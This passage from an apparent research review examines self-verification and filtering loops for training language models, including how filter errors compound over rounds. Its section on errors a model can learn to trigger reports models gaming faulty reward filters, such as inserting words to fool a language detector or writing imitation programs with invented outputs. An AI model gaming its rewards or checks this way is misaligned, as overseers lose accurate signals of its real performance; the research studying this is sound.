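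Over the same rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, so the 7B model could no longer answer some questions that it had occasionally answered correctly. This loss occurred with the 72B model as the judge but not with an answer key as the filter. Song and colleagues attribute it to the generator converging on wrong answers that the judge accepts.

### Trivia questions and sudoku

On Natural Questions, filtering did not raise any model's accuracy by as much as one point. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering changed this by +0.28 or −0.05 points, depending on the threshold. Filtering lowered accuracy in 13 of the 14 measurements for the seven Qwen-1.5 models, by up to 1.99 points.

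A model can check the solution to a mathematics problem one step at a time, and can sometimes test the result by substituting it into the problem. The answer "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital has no steps to check. A model that has learned that the capital is Canberra will usually answer correctly, and one that hasn't has little reason to reject "Sydney". Song and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they tested factual questions only with multiple choice, the method that failed for two of the larger models in mathematics. A model might do better if it wrote out related facts before judging an answer.

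Most models couldn't pick out their own correct solutions to 288 sudoku puzzles with a 4×4 grid, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than solving one. For puzzles of arbitrary size, solving is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the 4×4 puzzles and had a gap of −0.07 points. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this by 17.0 points, almost tripling it. Llama-3 70B and Yi-1.5 34B had negative gaps, so size alone was not enough. Song and colleagues suspect that models see many examples of checked mathematics in pretraining but few of checked sudoku.

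### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, dispute the result for factual questions. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as which drug cures a fictional disease, using ten differently worded sentences for each. During training, they asked each model to supply the answer, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them.

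When models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A self-judging loop might therefore recover some forgotten facts, if the generator still occasionally wrote the right answer. Models trained on a new answer to an old question gave only the new answer but still accepted both as correct.

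Davidson and colleagues argue that Song and colleagues found no gap between verifying and answering because models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough for the two abilities to converge. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the Qwen-2 family's accuracy of 41.5% or less. A mixture of facts that a model knows well and facts that it doesn't know at all would explain the result better, since neither kind produces a gap.

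The two studies also measure different things. Song and colleagues test whether a model can select the correct answers among its own. Davidson and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy at answering from its accuracy at judging answers that someone else supplies. A model that knew nothing could guess about half of these judgments correctly, which would give it a gap of 50 points. Davidson and colleagues also define a version that corrects for guessing, but they compare model sizes using the uncorrected gap.

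The next table shows how much this matters for commercial models at low reasoning effort. The figures are averages over questions about stock-market closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They are in percent, except for the last two columns, which are in percentage points.

| Model | Correct when answering | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Uncorrected gap | Net discrimination |
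|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 17 | 18 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 25 | 20 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 36 | 28 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 71 | 39 | −22 |

GPT-5.4 nano has the widest gap by this measure, but it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so using it as a filter would make the data worse.

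The better models can recognise facts that they fail to recall. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. At these rates, filtering would raise the share of correct answers from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues made the wrong scores by randomly changing real ones by up to ten points. Wrong scores that GPT-5.4 wrote itself would probably seem more plausible to it, and if it accepted 80% of those, filtering would not raise the share at all. They did not test selection among a model's own answers. One could do so by having GPT-5.4 write 20 scores for each game and judge every one.

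They distinguish these factual gaps from computational ones, as in sudoku, and from aesthetic ones, where a model recognises good writing that it rarely produces. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports an aesthetic gap in creative writing that grows with model size and the number of samples. A model trained with self-verification as its reward won 70.5% of human comparisons against Qwen3-4B. The self-rewarding loop likewise improved conversation more than mathematics.

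### Sharpening

A model that trains on its own verdicts receives no new information, so its gains need another explanation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that training "sharpens" the model, by making it produce more often the answers that it already rates highly. They assume that the original model is a good verifier. In their theory, its verdict on an answer is simply the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole answer:

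r(x, y) = log πbase(y | x)

This score can be useful because a model writes one token at a time and may miss its own most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely answers begin with A, so each has probability 0.06. Only one answer begins with B, so it has probability 0.4. A model that always chooses the most likely next token starts with A and ends up with one of the answers that has probability 0.06.

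Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the one the model assigned the highest probability. This often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. On MATH, one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini, tended to assign higher probability to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

They also prove that sharpening is expensive when the best answer is rare. The cost depends on a coverage coefficient:

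C = E[ 1 / πbase(y*(x) | x) ]

Here y*(x) is the model's most probable answer to prompt x. C is 100 if this answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, and 10,000 if the probability is 0.01%. In the hardest cases, any method that learns only from sampled answers and their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this requirement.

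The theory guarantees only that the model will learn its most probable answer, which may be wrong. If a model's most probable answer to the question about Australia is "Sydney", sharpening makes that mistake more frequent. The results on Natural Questions suggest that the assumption of a good verifier often fails for facts. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that training a model on its own verdicts mainly increased its confidence in solution paths it already had.

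### A model of how the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the course of training with two equations:

dUs/dt = −α·E and dUv/dt = −β·E, where E ≈ k·(Us − Uv) − b

Us is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, measured as their negative log-probability. Uv is the same measure for answers that the model selects from several samples by dropping those it grades poorly and taking the most probable per token from the rest. Lower values count as better. The equations assume that the difference Us − Uv drives both improvements, and α, β, k and b are constants to fit to the data. If α is larger than β, the difference shrinks exponentially towards b/k, which need not be zero.

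The limit depends strongly on β. Suppose Us starts at 100, Uv starts at 80, and b is 0. If β is zero, Us falls to 80 and stops, because the selected answers never improve. If β is half of α, Us and Uv both fall to 60.

Sun and colleagues fitted the resulting curves to ten rounds of training, and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty. The model's accuracy on MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. The fit is modest support for the theory, since many curves that level off would fit ten points well. The training also minimised Uv directly, and a model can become more certain of wrong answers. The equations can't describe a regression, because they assume that the difference moves both quantities in the right direction.

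The remaining difference of b/k is in uncertainty, so it does not contradict the near-zero gap in accuracy that Song and colleagues found.

### Training a model to verify

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether a model becomes a better judge as it learns to solve problems, as the equations might suggest. They trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. They trained another copy only to judge whether its own solutions were correct, giving it equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and checking its verdicts against an answer key.

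The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and accuracy at judging solutions written by a different model, both in percent.

| Model | Solving, after solving training | Solving, after judging training | Judging, original model | Judging, after solving training | Judging, after judging training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
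| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't improve a model's judging, but that learning to judge improves its solving. Their results support the first claim only for the two smaller models. Training the 7B model to solve problems raised its judging accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge. The second claim has stronger support, since models trained to judge solved problems as well on average as models trained to solve them, at every size. Training to judge also made the 7B model's solutions about a quarter as long.

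This conflicts less with the solver-verifier model than it seems to, because Sun and colleagues' measure of verification reflects the quality of the selected answers, which improves when the generator does, even if the judging stays the same. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, raising the generator's accuracy from 50% to 70% raises the accuracy of the selected answers from 67% to 82%.

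The averages hide differences between tests. The 7B model scored 3.8 points higher on MATH-500 after training to judge than after training to solve, but 6.4 points lower on AIME25, which has harder problems. Alternating between the two kinds of training reduced the AIME25 deficit to 0.4 points and raised the average to 40.3%.

The answer key gave these models outside information that a purely self-judging loop lacks. A developer could train a judge this way in mathematics, but not directly for essays or advice. Chen and colleagues did not test whether better judgment in mathematics carries over to other domains.

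## Replacing the model's own verdicts with correct answers on logic puzzles

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi and colleagues at Google measured how much a self-judging loop loses through its filter. They ran the same loop on logic puzzles twice, once with the model's own verdicts and once with an answer key. After one round, Gemma 3 4B had gained about 60% as much from its own verdicts as from correct answers. In the next round, the run using its own verdicts fell much further behind.

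### Knights and knaves

In each puzzle, every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The task is to work out who is which. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Anna and I are both knights". If Anna were a knave, her statement would be false and Ben would be a knight. But then Ben's statement would be true, which contradicts Anna being a knave. So Anna is a knight and Ben is a knave, which is consistent with his statement being false.

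The puzzles come from Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, who express them as a formula. Write Bᵢ for "person i is a knight" and Sᵢ for that person's statement. A solution must then make

(B₁ ⇔ S₁) ∧ (B₂ ⇔ S₂) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⇔ Sₙ)

true. There are 2ⁿ possible answers, so 4 for two people and 256 for eight, but checking one answer only requires going through the statements once. The dataset has 200 training puzzles with two people, 1,000 for each size from three to eight, and 100 test puzzles of every size.

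Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with two to eight. An answer counted as correct only if it identified everyone correctly, so random guessing would score about 19% on puzzles with two or three people, 5% with four or five, 1% with six to eight, and 7% overall.

### Sixteen verdicts on every answer

The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. The loop labelled an answer right if the share of favourable verdicts was at least a threshold τ, labelled it wrong if the share of unfavourable verdicts was at least τ, and otherwise discarded it. At τ = 0.6, an answer needed at least 10 favourable verdicts to be labelled right and at most 6 to be labelled wrong. Each DPO pair combined an answer labelled right with one labelled wrong for the same puzzle. The comparison runs used an answer key to label the answers instead.

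Repeated voting cancels out random slips but not consistent mistakes. On a test set of 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the untrained 4B model accepted 26 correct and 21 wrong answers at τ = 0.6. At least 60% of its verdicts on each of those 21 wrong answers were therefore mistaken. Its net discrimination was 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few answers.

Some of the 24 false rejections may have been reasonable. The model was prompted to judge whether the reasoning was valid, but the answer key covered only the conclusion. Invalid reasoning can still lead to a correct conclusion, and on a two-person puzzle a guess is right a quarter of the time.

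### Results by puzzle size

The table gives the 4B model's accuracy in percent, using the best threshold for each kind of self-filtering. The curriculum had two rounds, the first on puzzles with two or three people and the second on puzzles with four or five.

| Filter and training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
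| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own verdicts, curriculum | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| Answer key, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Answer key, curriculum | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Self-filtering helped at every size, including sizes the model had not trained on, but even three rounds of it helped less than one round with correct answers. The figure for three rounds is also somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the best of four thresholds the researchers tried in the third round. The other three gave 40.4% to 42.6%, below the 43.3% the model had reached after two rounds.

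Qi and colleagues also combined the two filters within the curriculum:

| | Second round: own verdicts | Second round: answer key |
|---|---|---|
| First round: own verdicts | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| First round: answer key | 48.0 | 53.3 |

When the second round used the answer key, the choice of filter in the first round did not affect the average. The model's own verdicts were good enough to prepare it for training on correct answers, but they could not replace the answer key in the second round.

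The model mostly became more reliable at puzzles it could already solve sometimes. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) was 78.0% before training and 78.8% after three rounds of self-filtering. Random guessing would score about 60% on this measure, which weakens this evidence. There is no pass@32 figure for training with the answer key, so it is unclear whether correct answers would have helped the model solve puzzles it previously could not.

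### Smaller and larger models

The 1B model started at 7.8% accuracy, about the level of random guessing. Filtering with its own verdicts raised accuracy to 8.4% at the strictest threshold and lowered it to between 5.6% and 6.5% at the other three. This is unsurprising, since the model accepted 32% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Filtering with the answer key raised accuracy to 12.5%, so the model had some capacity to learn.

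The 12B model rose from 47.5% to 51.1% with its own verdicts and to 53.6% with the answer key. In a more elaborate loop, the model criticised and revised its answers for up to four rounds, and whenever it rejected one version and accepted the next, the two formed a pair. This brought the 12B model to 52.8%, nearly matching the answer-key result. But the answer-key run had only one round and no revision. A second round with the answer key took the 4B model from 46.6% to 53.3%, and might also have raised the 12B model further above the revision result.

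Revision can also make correct answers wrong. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one revision step corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model's revisions introduced about as many errors as they fixed, and training on them left its accuracy at 7.8%. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 17.3% to only 19.4% with either kind of self-filtering, but to 30.6% with the answer key.

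At one setting, τ = 0.8, the 12B model's overall accuracy stayed at 47.5%, which hid a rise from 77.7% to 80.5% on the smallest puzzles and a drop from 24.4% to 21.2% on the largest. The drop is somewhat larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, but it comes from a single training run.

### Other reasoning benchmarks

The researchers also ran the self-filtering loop on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems that includes proofs and other questions without checkable answers. TabMWP consists of word problems about tables, and MATHHard is the hardest level of MATH.

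| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2 → 89.0 | 90.2 → 90.6 |
| MATH500 | 75.8 → 77.4 | 73.5 → 76.0 |
| MATHHard | 53.7 → 55.1 | 49.7 → 51.5 |
| TabMWP | 84.5 → 87.4 | 91.9 → 92.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 31.0 → 33.2 | 18.1 → 17.6 |

The two declines are too small to count as regressions, and Gemma's starting GSM8K score comes from its developers' own report. Doubling the data to 40,000 examples slightly lowered Gemma's scores on TabMWP and the logic puzzles.

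Qi and colleagues suggest that the gains were small because the model can't reliably judge open-ended solutions. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it without an answer key for these problems. In a check on 60 questions, Gemma 3 4B judged 81% to 89% of MATH solutions correctly, depending on the prompt, compared with 53% to 60% for the logic puzzles. It also solves about three quarters of MATH problems, so a judge that accepted every solution would score fairly well there.

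### How much of the gap comes from filter accuracy

Swapping the filter changed which answers could be paired, as well as how accurately they were labeled. The model's verdicts left out answers it was unsure about, and could pair two right answers or two wrong ones. The answer key labeled all eight answers to each puzzle, but produced no pair when all were right or all were wrong. The paper doesn't report how many pairs each filter produced.

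Label accuracy alone doesn't explain the results well. If the 4B model judged each answer independently at the rates in the 100-answer test, it would put the right answer first in about 60% of the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the 50 correct answers and 9 of the 50 wrong ones, which would raise this figure to 88%. The second round of self-filtering should therefore have come much closer than the first to the gain available with the answer key. Instead, the first round gained 9.7 of the 15.6 available points, and the second gained 2.6 of 12.5.

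One possible reason is that the model tended to accept the mistakes it still made after training, which the 100-answer test may not have captured. Song and colleagues saw the generation-verification gap shrink to almost nothing over a few rounds. Another possible reason is that the filter removed the most useful examples. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model trained in a loop with such a filter would learn mainly from puzzles it already finds easy.

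The number of examples could matter too. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 made the 4B model's labels more accurate, but its accuracy after training rose from 38.4% to 40.7% and then slipped to 39.6% and 39.7%. Qi and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to a shortage of data at high thresholds. In Zhou and colleagues' video-game experiment, however, training on 8 accepted games still gave about half the gain of training on all 67.

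*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) found that correct labels can also add little. In six combinations of a small image-and-text model and a Gemini judge, DPO on the judge's preferences lowered accuracy on unseen exam questions by an average of 1.4 points. Ordering the answers by correctness instead raised it by only 0.8 points, even though accuracy on the training questions rose by 6.7. Without an answer key, keeping only pairs in which the judge was highly confident about the preferred answer raised accuracy on unseen questions by 1.0 point, about as much as correct labels did.

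The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within a point of the noise-free result. But when a 4B model judged the programs instead, the best score was 0.704, against 0.900 with real tests and 0.871 with a 30B judge. These judge results come from single runs, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

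Wrong labels probably account for a large part of the gap on the logic puzzles, especially for the 1B model, whose verdicts were close to random. But the experiment can't measure their share. A cleaner test would keep the examples the model selected and change only the labels. A later section covers an experiment that compares filters using the same amount of data.

### Training a verifier with reference solutions

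If a model's own verdicts are too weak, one remedy is to train the judge using correct answers. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) builds on the finding that a model can often find the flaw in a solution when shown a correct one beside it. Wu and Raghunathan gave one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and had it judge the generator's attempts. To get a verifier that doesn't need the reference solution, they trained a second copy to match the first copy's verdicts and written feedback from the attempt alone, and also rewarded it for correct verdicts.

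The first test used the trained verifier without training the generator. The generator wrote a solution, the verifier accepted it or explained what was wrong, and the generator revised it, for up to 20 rounds. The test covered about 150 "hard" competition problems, which the original model solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, and about 150 "hardest" ones, which it had failed in all 32 attempts. The trained verifier raised final accuracy on the hard problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. On the hardest problems, accuracy reached 5.5%, about twice the result with an untrained verifier. On two similar sets of science questions, the same method raised accuracy from 11.4% to 42.4% and from 2.1% to 21.0%.

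The alternatives did much worse in mathematics. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and fine-tuning it on judgments written by the copy with the reference solution did not help. The researchers then supplied correct verdicts and varied only the comments to measure their separate value. On the hard problems, an untrained verifier's comments added 5.2 points over just stating that the solution seemed wrong, and the trained verifier's added another 3.2. The trained verifier's comments are not always sound. One published example marks an elapsed time of 140 hours as incorrect and then gives 140 hours as the correct figure.

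They also trained the generator inside this loop, starting from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, without any verifier, and after 20 rounds of feedback.

| Further training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With the model's own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| With the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2 | 43.3 |

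Most of the improvement on the first attempt came from practising revision, and the trained verifier added only 1.4 points. The version with the model's own feedback still used an answer key to reward the final solution, although Wu and Raghunathan describe it as using no oracle. So their verifier never replaced the answer key as the training filter. It might do better in that role than an untrained verifier, because when both accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of the solutions the trained verifier accepted were correct.

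### Problems the model writes and an interpreter answers

For some tasks, a program can supply the correct answer to a problem that the model made up. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) had Qwen3-4B write short Lua programs and predict each program's output four times. Programs with at least one wrong prediction went into the training set, with the interpreter's output as the answer. Unlike rejection-sampling fine-tuning, this method can use problems that the model never solves.

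The training collection grew over three rounds to 300, then 900, then 2,100 programs. In each round, Schröder trained a new set of added parameters from the original model on the whole collection, and repeated the procedure with four random seeds. The final test used 2,340 new programs, generated by code after the training runs.

| Training | Programs | Accuracy on the new exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3 |
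| Round 1 | 300 | 8.7 |
| Round 2 | 900 | 13.8 |
| Round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7 |
| Round 3 data, new training seed | 2,100 | 16.9 |
| Single round, programs from the original model | 2,100 | 14.6 |

Accuracy doubled, but the experiment did not meet Schröder's preregistered success criteria because the first round had no clear effect. An earlier exam had shown large gains in that round, but it consisted of programs that the original model had failed to predict, so the score was almost bound to rise.

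The single-round control achieved about three quarters of the improvement without repeated rounds. The remaining 2.1 points could be due to chance (95% interval −0.2 to 4.6). On the earlier exam, the third-round models gave wrong answers on 14% to 30% of the programs that their predecessors had answered correctly. Much of this turnover is noise rather than forgetting, since retraining on identical data with another seed also changed many answers on the new exam while average accuracy hardly moved.

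All of these models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. When Schröder allowed the original model to reason, it answered at least 47.3% of the new exam correctly. The training therefore made the model better at predicting a program's output directly, but it still did far worse than the original model did by working through the code.

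## How filter errors accumulate over rounds of training

On the logic puzzles, filtering with the model's own verdicts gave about 60% of the gain from filtering with correct answers in the first round, and a much smaller share in the second. Even a filter that never changes can produce this pattern, because each round of selection changes which mistakes reach the filter in the next.

### A rule for many rounds

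Sort the possible answers to a prompt into types, such as correct answers and particular mistakes. Let pᵢ be the starting share of type i and aᵢ the rate at which the filter accepts it. Filtering multiplies each share by its acceptance rate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If training reproduces the filtered mix exactly, the next round multiplies by the same rates again. After t rounds, the share of type i is

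pᵢ(t) = pᵢ·aᵢᵗ / Σⱼ pⱼ·aⱼᵗ

The rescaling affects all types equally, so the ratio of any two types is

pᵢ(t) / pⱼ(t) = (pᵢ / pⱼ)·(aᵢ / aⱼ)ᵗ

The type with the highest acceptance rate therefore wins in the end, however rare it was at the start.

An invented example shows how an early gain can turn into a loss. In it, 60% of the model's answers are correct, and the filter accepts 85% of those. Another 35% contain scattered errors, all different, and the filter accepts 10% of those. The remaining 5% share one convincing error, and the filter accepts 95% of those. The last two columns show how the filter performs on the answers the model writes after each round.

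| Rounds | Correct | Scattered errors | Convincing error | Share accepted | Net discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.861 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.007 | 0.094 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.873 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.000 | 0.202 | 0.87 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 0.565 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.89 | −0.10 |

Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.86 and peaks at 0.90 in round two, then falls to 0.80 by round ten and below its starting value in round 19. A developer who tested the filter before training would have missed the problem. The test would have shown a net discrimination of 0.64, because the false-positive rate is an average over the generator's mistakes, and most of those are easy to catch at the start. Two rounds later, nearly all the remaining mistakes are convincing ones, which the filter accepts more often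 than correct answers. The share of accepted answers keeps rising in the meantime, so tracking it would not reveal the decline.

Small differences in acceptance rates can decide the long-run outcome. If the filter accepted the convincing error 80% of the time instead of 95%, correct answers would have the highest acceptance rate and accuracy would approach 1. But the initial net discrimination would rise only from 0.64 to 0.66.

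Real training departs from this rule in several ways. The model copies the accepted answers inexactly, and it draws only a few samples per prompt. With eight samples, an answer with a share of 5% fails to appear about two thirds of the time, so whether it enters the training data depends on chance. The acceptance rates can also change, especially when the generator judges its own answers. Finally, the rule applies to each prompt separately, so the average can combine prompts where accuracy is heading towards 1 with prompts where a convincing error is driving it towards 0.

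Restarting each round from the original model, as STaR and ReST-EM do, makes no difference in this idealization, because the training answers still come from the latest model. Adding verified correct answers helps. In the example, once the scattered errors are gone, the convincing error shrinks if verified answers make up at least 11% of each round's training data.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

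Now suppose a filter gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, chosen at random each time. It accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of every kind of wrong answer, so its net discrimination is 0.60, slightly worse than in the example above. Accuracy would still rise from 0.60 to 0.86, then 0.96, then 0.99 over three rounds, because the filter doesn't consistently favor any particular mistake.

Rad and colleagues studied this case in reinforcement learning. An answer's advantage, A, is the amount by which its reward exceeds the average for its group, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. They show that an update with a penalty for moving away from the current model multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηA), where η is the step size, before rescaling. Repeated updates therefore compound much as acceptance rates do in the many-round rule. For the version without the penalty, when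 there is one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, they derive the equation

dw/dt = −η·(J/σ)·w²·(1 − w)²

Here w is the share of wrong answers, J is net discrimination and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other terms are all positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. While J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change where the model ends up, a result described in the paper as "rate, not fate". The paper estimates that training needs roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

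To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversed the test results at fixed rates. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on 594 other problems. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 12.8%.

| Net discrimination | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
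| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The order fits the theory, and the last row shows a collapse even though its checker is only slightly worse than a coin toss. But the experiment doesn't show that noise leaves the final result unchanged, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier runs were still well behind. The theory also assumes no penalty for departing from a fixed reference model. When Rad and colleagues add one, the trained model settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and longer training no longer makes up for the noise.

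The two rows with a net discrimination of 0.3 differ because of σ. When 87% of programs are wrong, a checker that accepts 70% of the wrong ones spreads rewards widely (σ = 0.44). A checker that accepts only a few programs, all of them correct, gives a σ of 0.19. According to the equation, the model should initially learn about 2.3 times as fast with the second checker. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because many groups of eight programs would contain no accepted program and give no signal.

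Plesner and colleagues found noise less harmful, partly because they reversed the test results for a whole group of answers at once and drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up. The average score was 1.4 points lower than with noise-free training when they reversed 25% of groups, 2.0 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The small losses are uncertain, since at 20% noise the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

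Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability π, the expected advantage is

(1 − π)·A + π·(−A) = (1 − 2π)·A

At 30% noise, the signal falls to 0.4 times its noise-free strength but still points in the right direction. Reversing individual answers does more damage than reversing whole groups, because it scrambles the ranking within a group. With 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.864 when single answers were reversed, compared with 0.900 without noise. Most of these comparisons rest on one to six runs.

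Plesner and colleagues' runs with model judges are closer to the convincing-error example. With the 4B judge, the true score fell from its early peak of 0.704 to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. The judge accepted more than 90% of correct programs, so its weakness was accepting wrong ones. The claim in the title, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, therefore fits their random noise better than it fits this judge. They state that their controlled experiments don't cover errors that persist from one encounter to the next.

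### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers. A program can check such sums exactly, so they could add specific errors to the filter and still track true accuracy. With a correct filter, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

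Random filter errors at moderate rates only delayed learning. A filter that rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format also only delayed it, because the models stopped using that format. A filter that rejected every answer in English caused a longer delay, but the models still learned. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

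Wrongly accepted answers did much more harm. One filter accepted anything close to the right number. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, and accuracy stalled, because a filter that accepts everything does not favor exact answers. Other filters accepted any output that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct filter.

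The difference lies in what else changed with the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start and then worked through the sum as before. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

C = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain the trigger

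A* is the advantage that a correct filter would have given. A positive C means outputs with the trigger are better than average. The experiments used many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when C was negative and to a plateau when C was positive. Rare phrases could spread along with correct answers when C was positive, but died out before doing any harm when C was negative.

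The collapse fits the many-round rule if the rule is applied to the methods a model uses. These filters accepted every correct answer and every answer with the trigger, so the rule seems to predict a constant ratio between the two. But a model can't just decide to write correct answers. It can more easily learn to choose a method, and the filter accepts a method's answers at a rate that depends on how often the method produces a correct answer or the trigger. Suppose that ordinary working gives the right sum 20% of the time, and that 10% of answers imitate a program and are all wrong. The filter accepts 20% of the ordinary answers and all of the imitations. If ordinary working doesn't improve, the share of imitations rises from 10% to 36%, 74% and 93% over three rounds.

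A filter with a lower overall error rate can produce worse results. A filter that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. But it led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating between the faulty filter and a correct one. Using the correct filter in one step out of ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it in every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. Adding verified answers in the many-round example had a similar effect, although the amount needed depends on how strongly the faulty filter favours the error.

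These are artificial errors in a single task, and the study doesn't measure how often real filters make similar ones. The results do imply that if a filter rejects every answer in a domain, the model has nothing to learn from there, so its performance in that domain can at best plateau. If the filter rejects only some styles of correct answer, the model can change its style.

### What a real test suite rewarded

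Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied persistent errors that occurred naturally. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and a later extension, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained small models on the same 250 problems using one set of tests or the other, with all other settings identical. The main model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. Zhang registered the main predictions before collecting the data and repeated the experiment with two other model families.

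The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on problems outside the training set, models trained with the better tests scored only 0.20 points higher. The 90% interval, from −0.42 to 0.74, was well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance. The weak tests therefore made training look more successful than it was, but had little measurable effect on the average score outside the training set.

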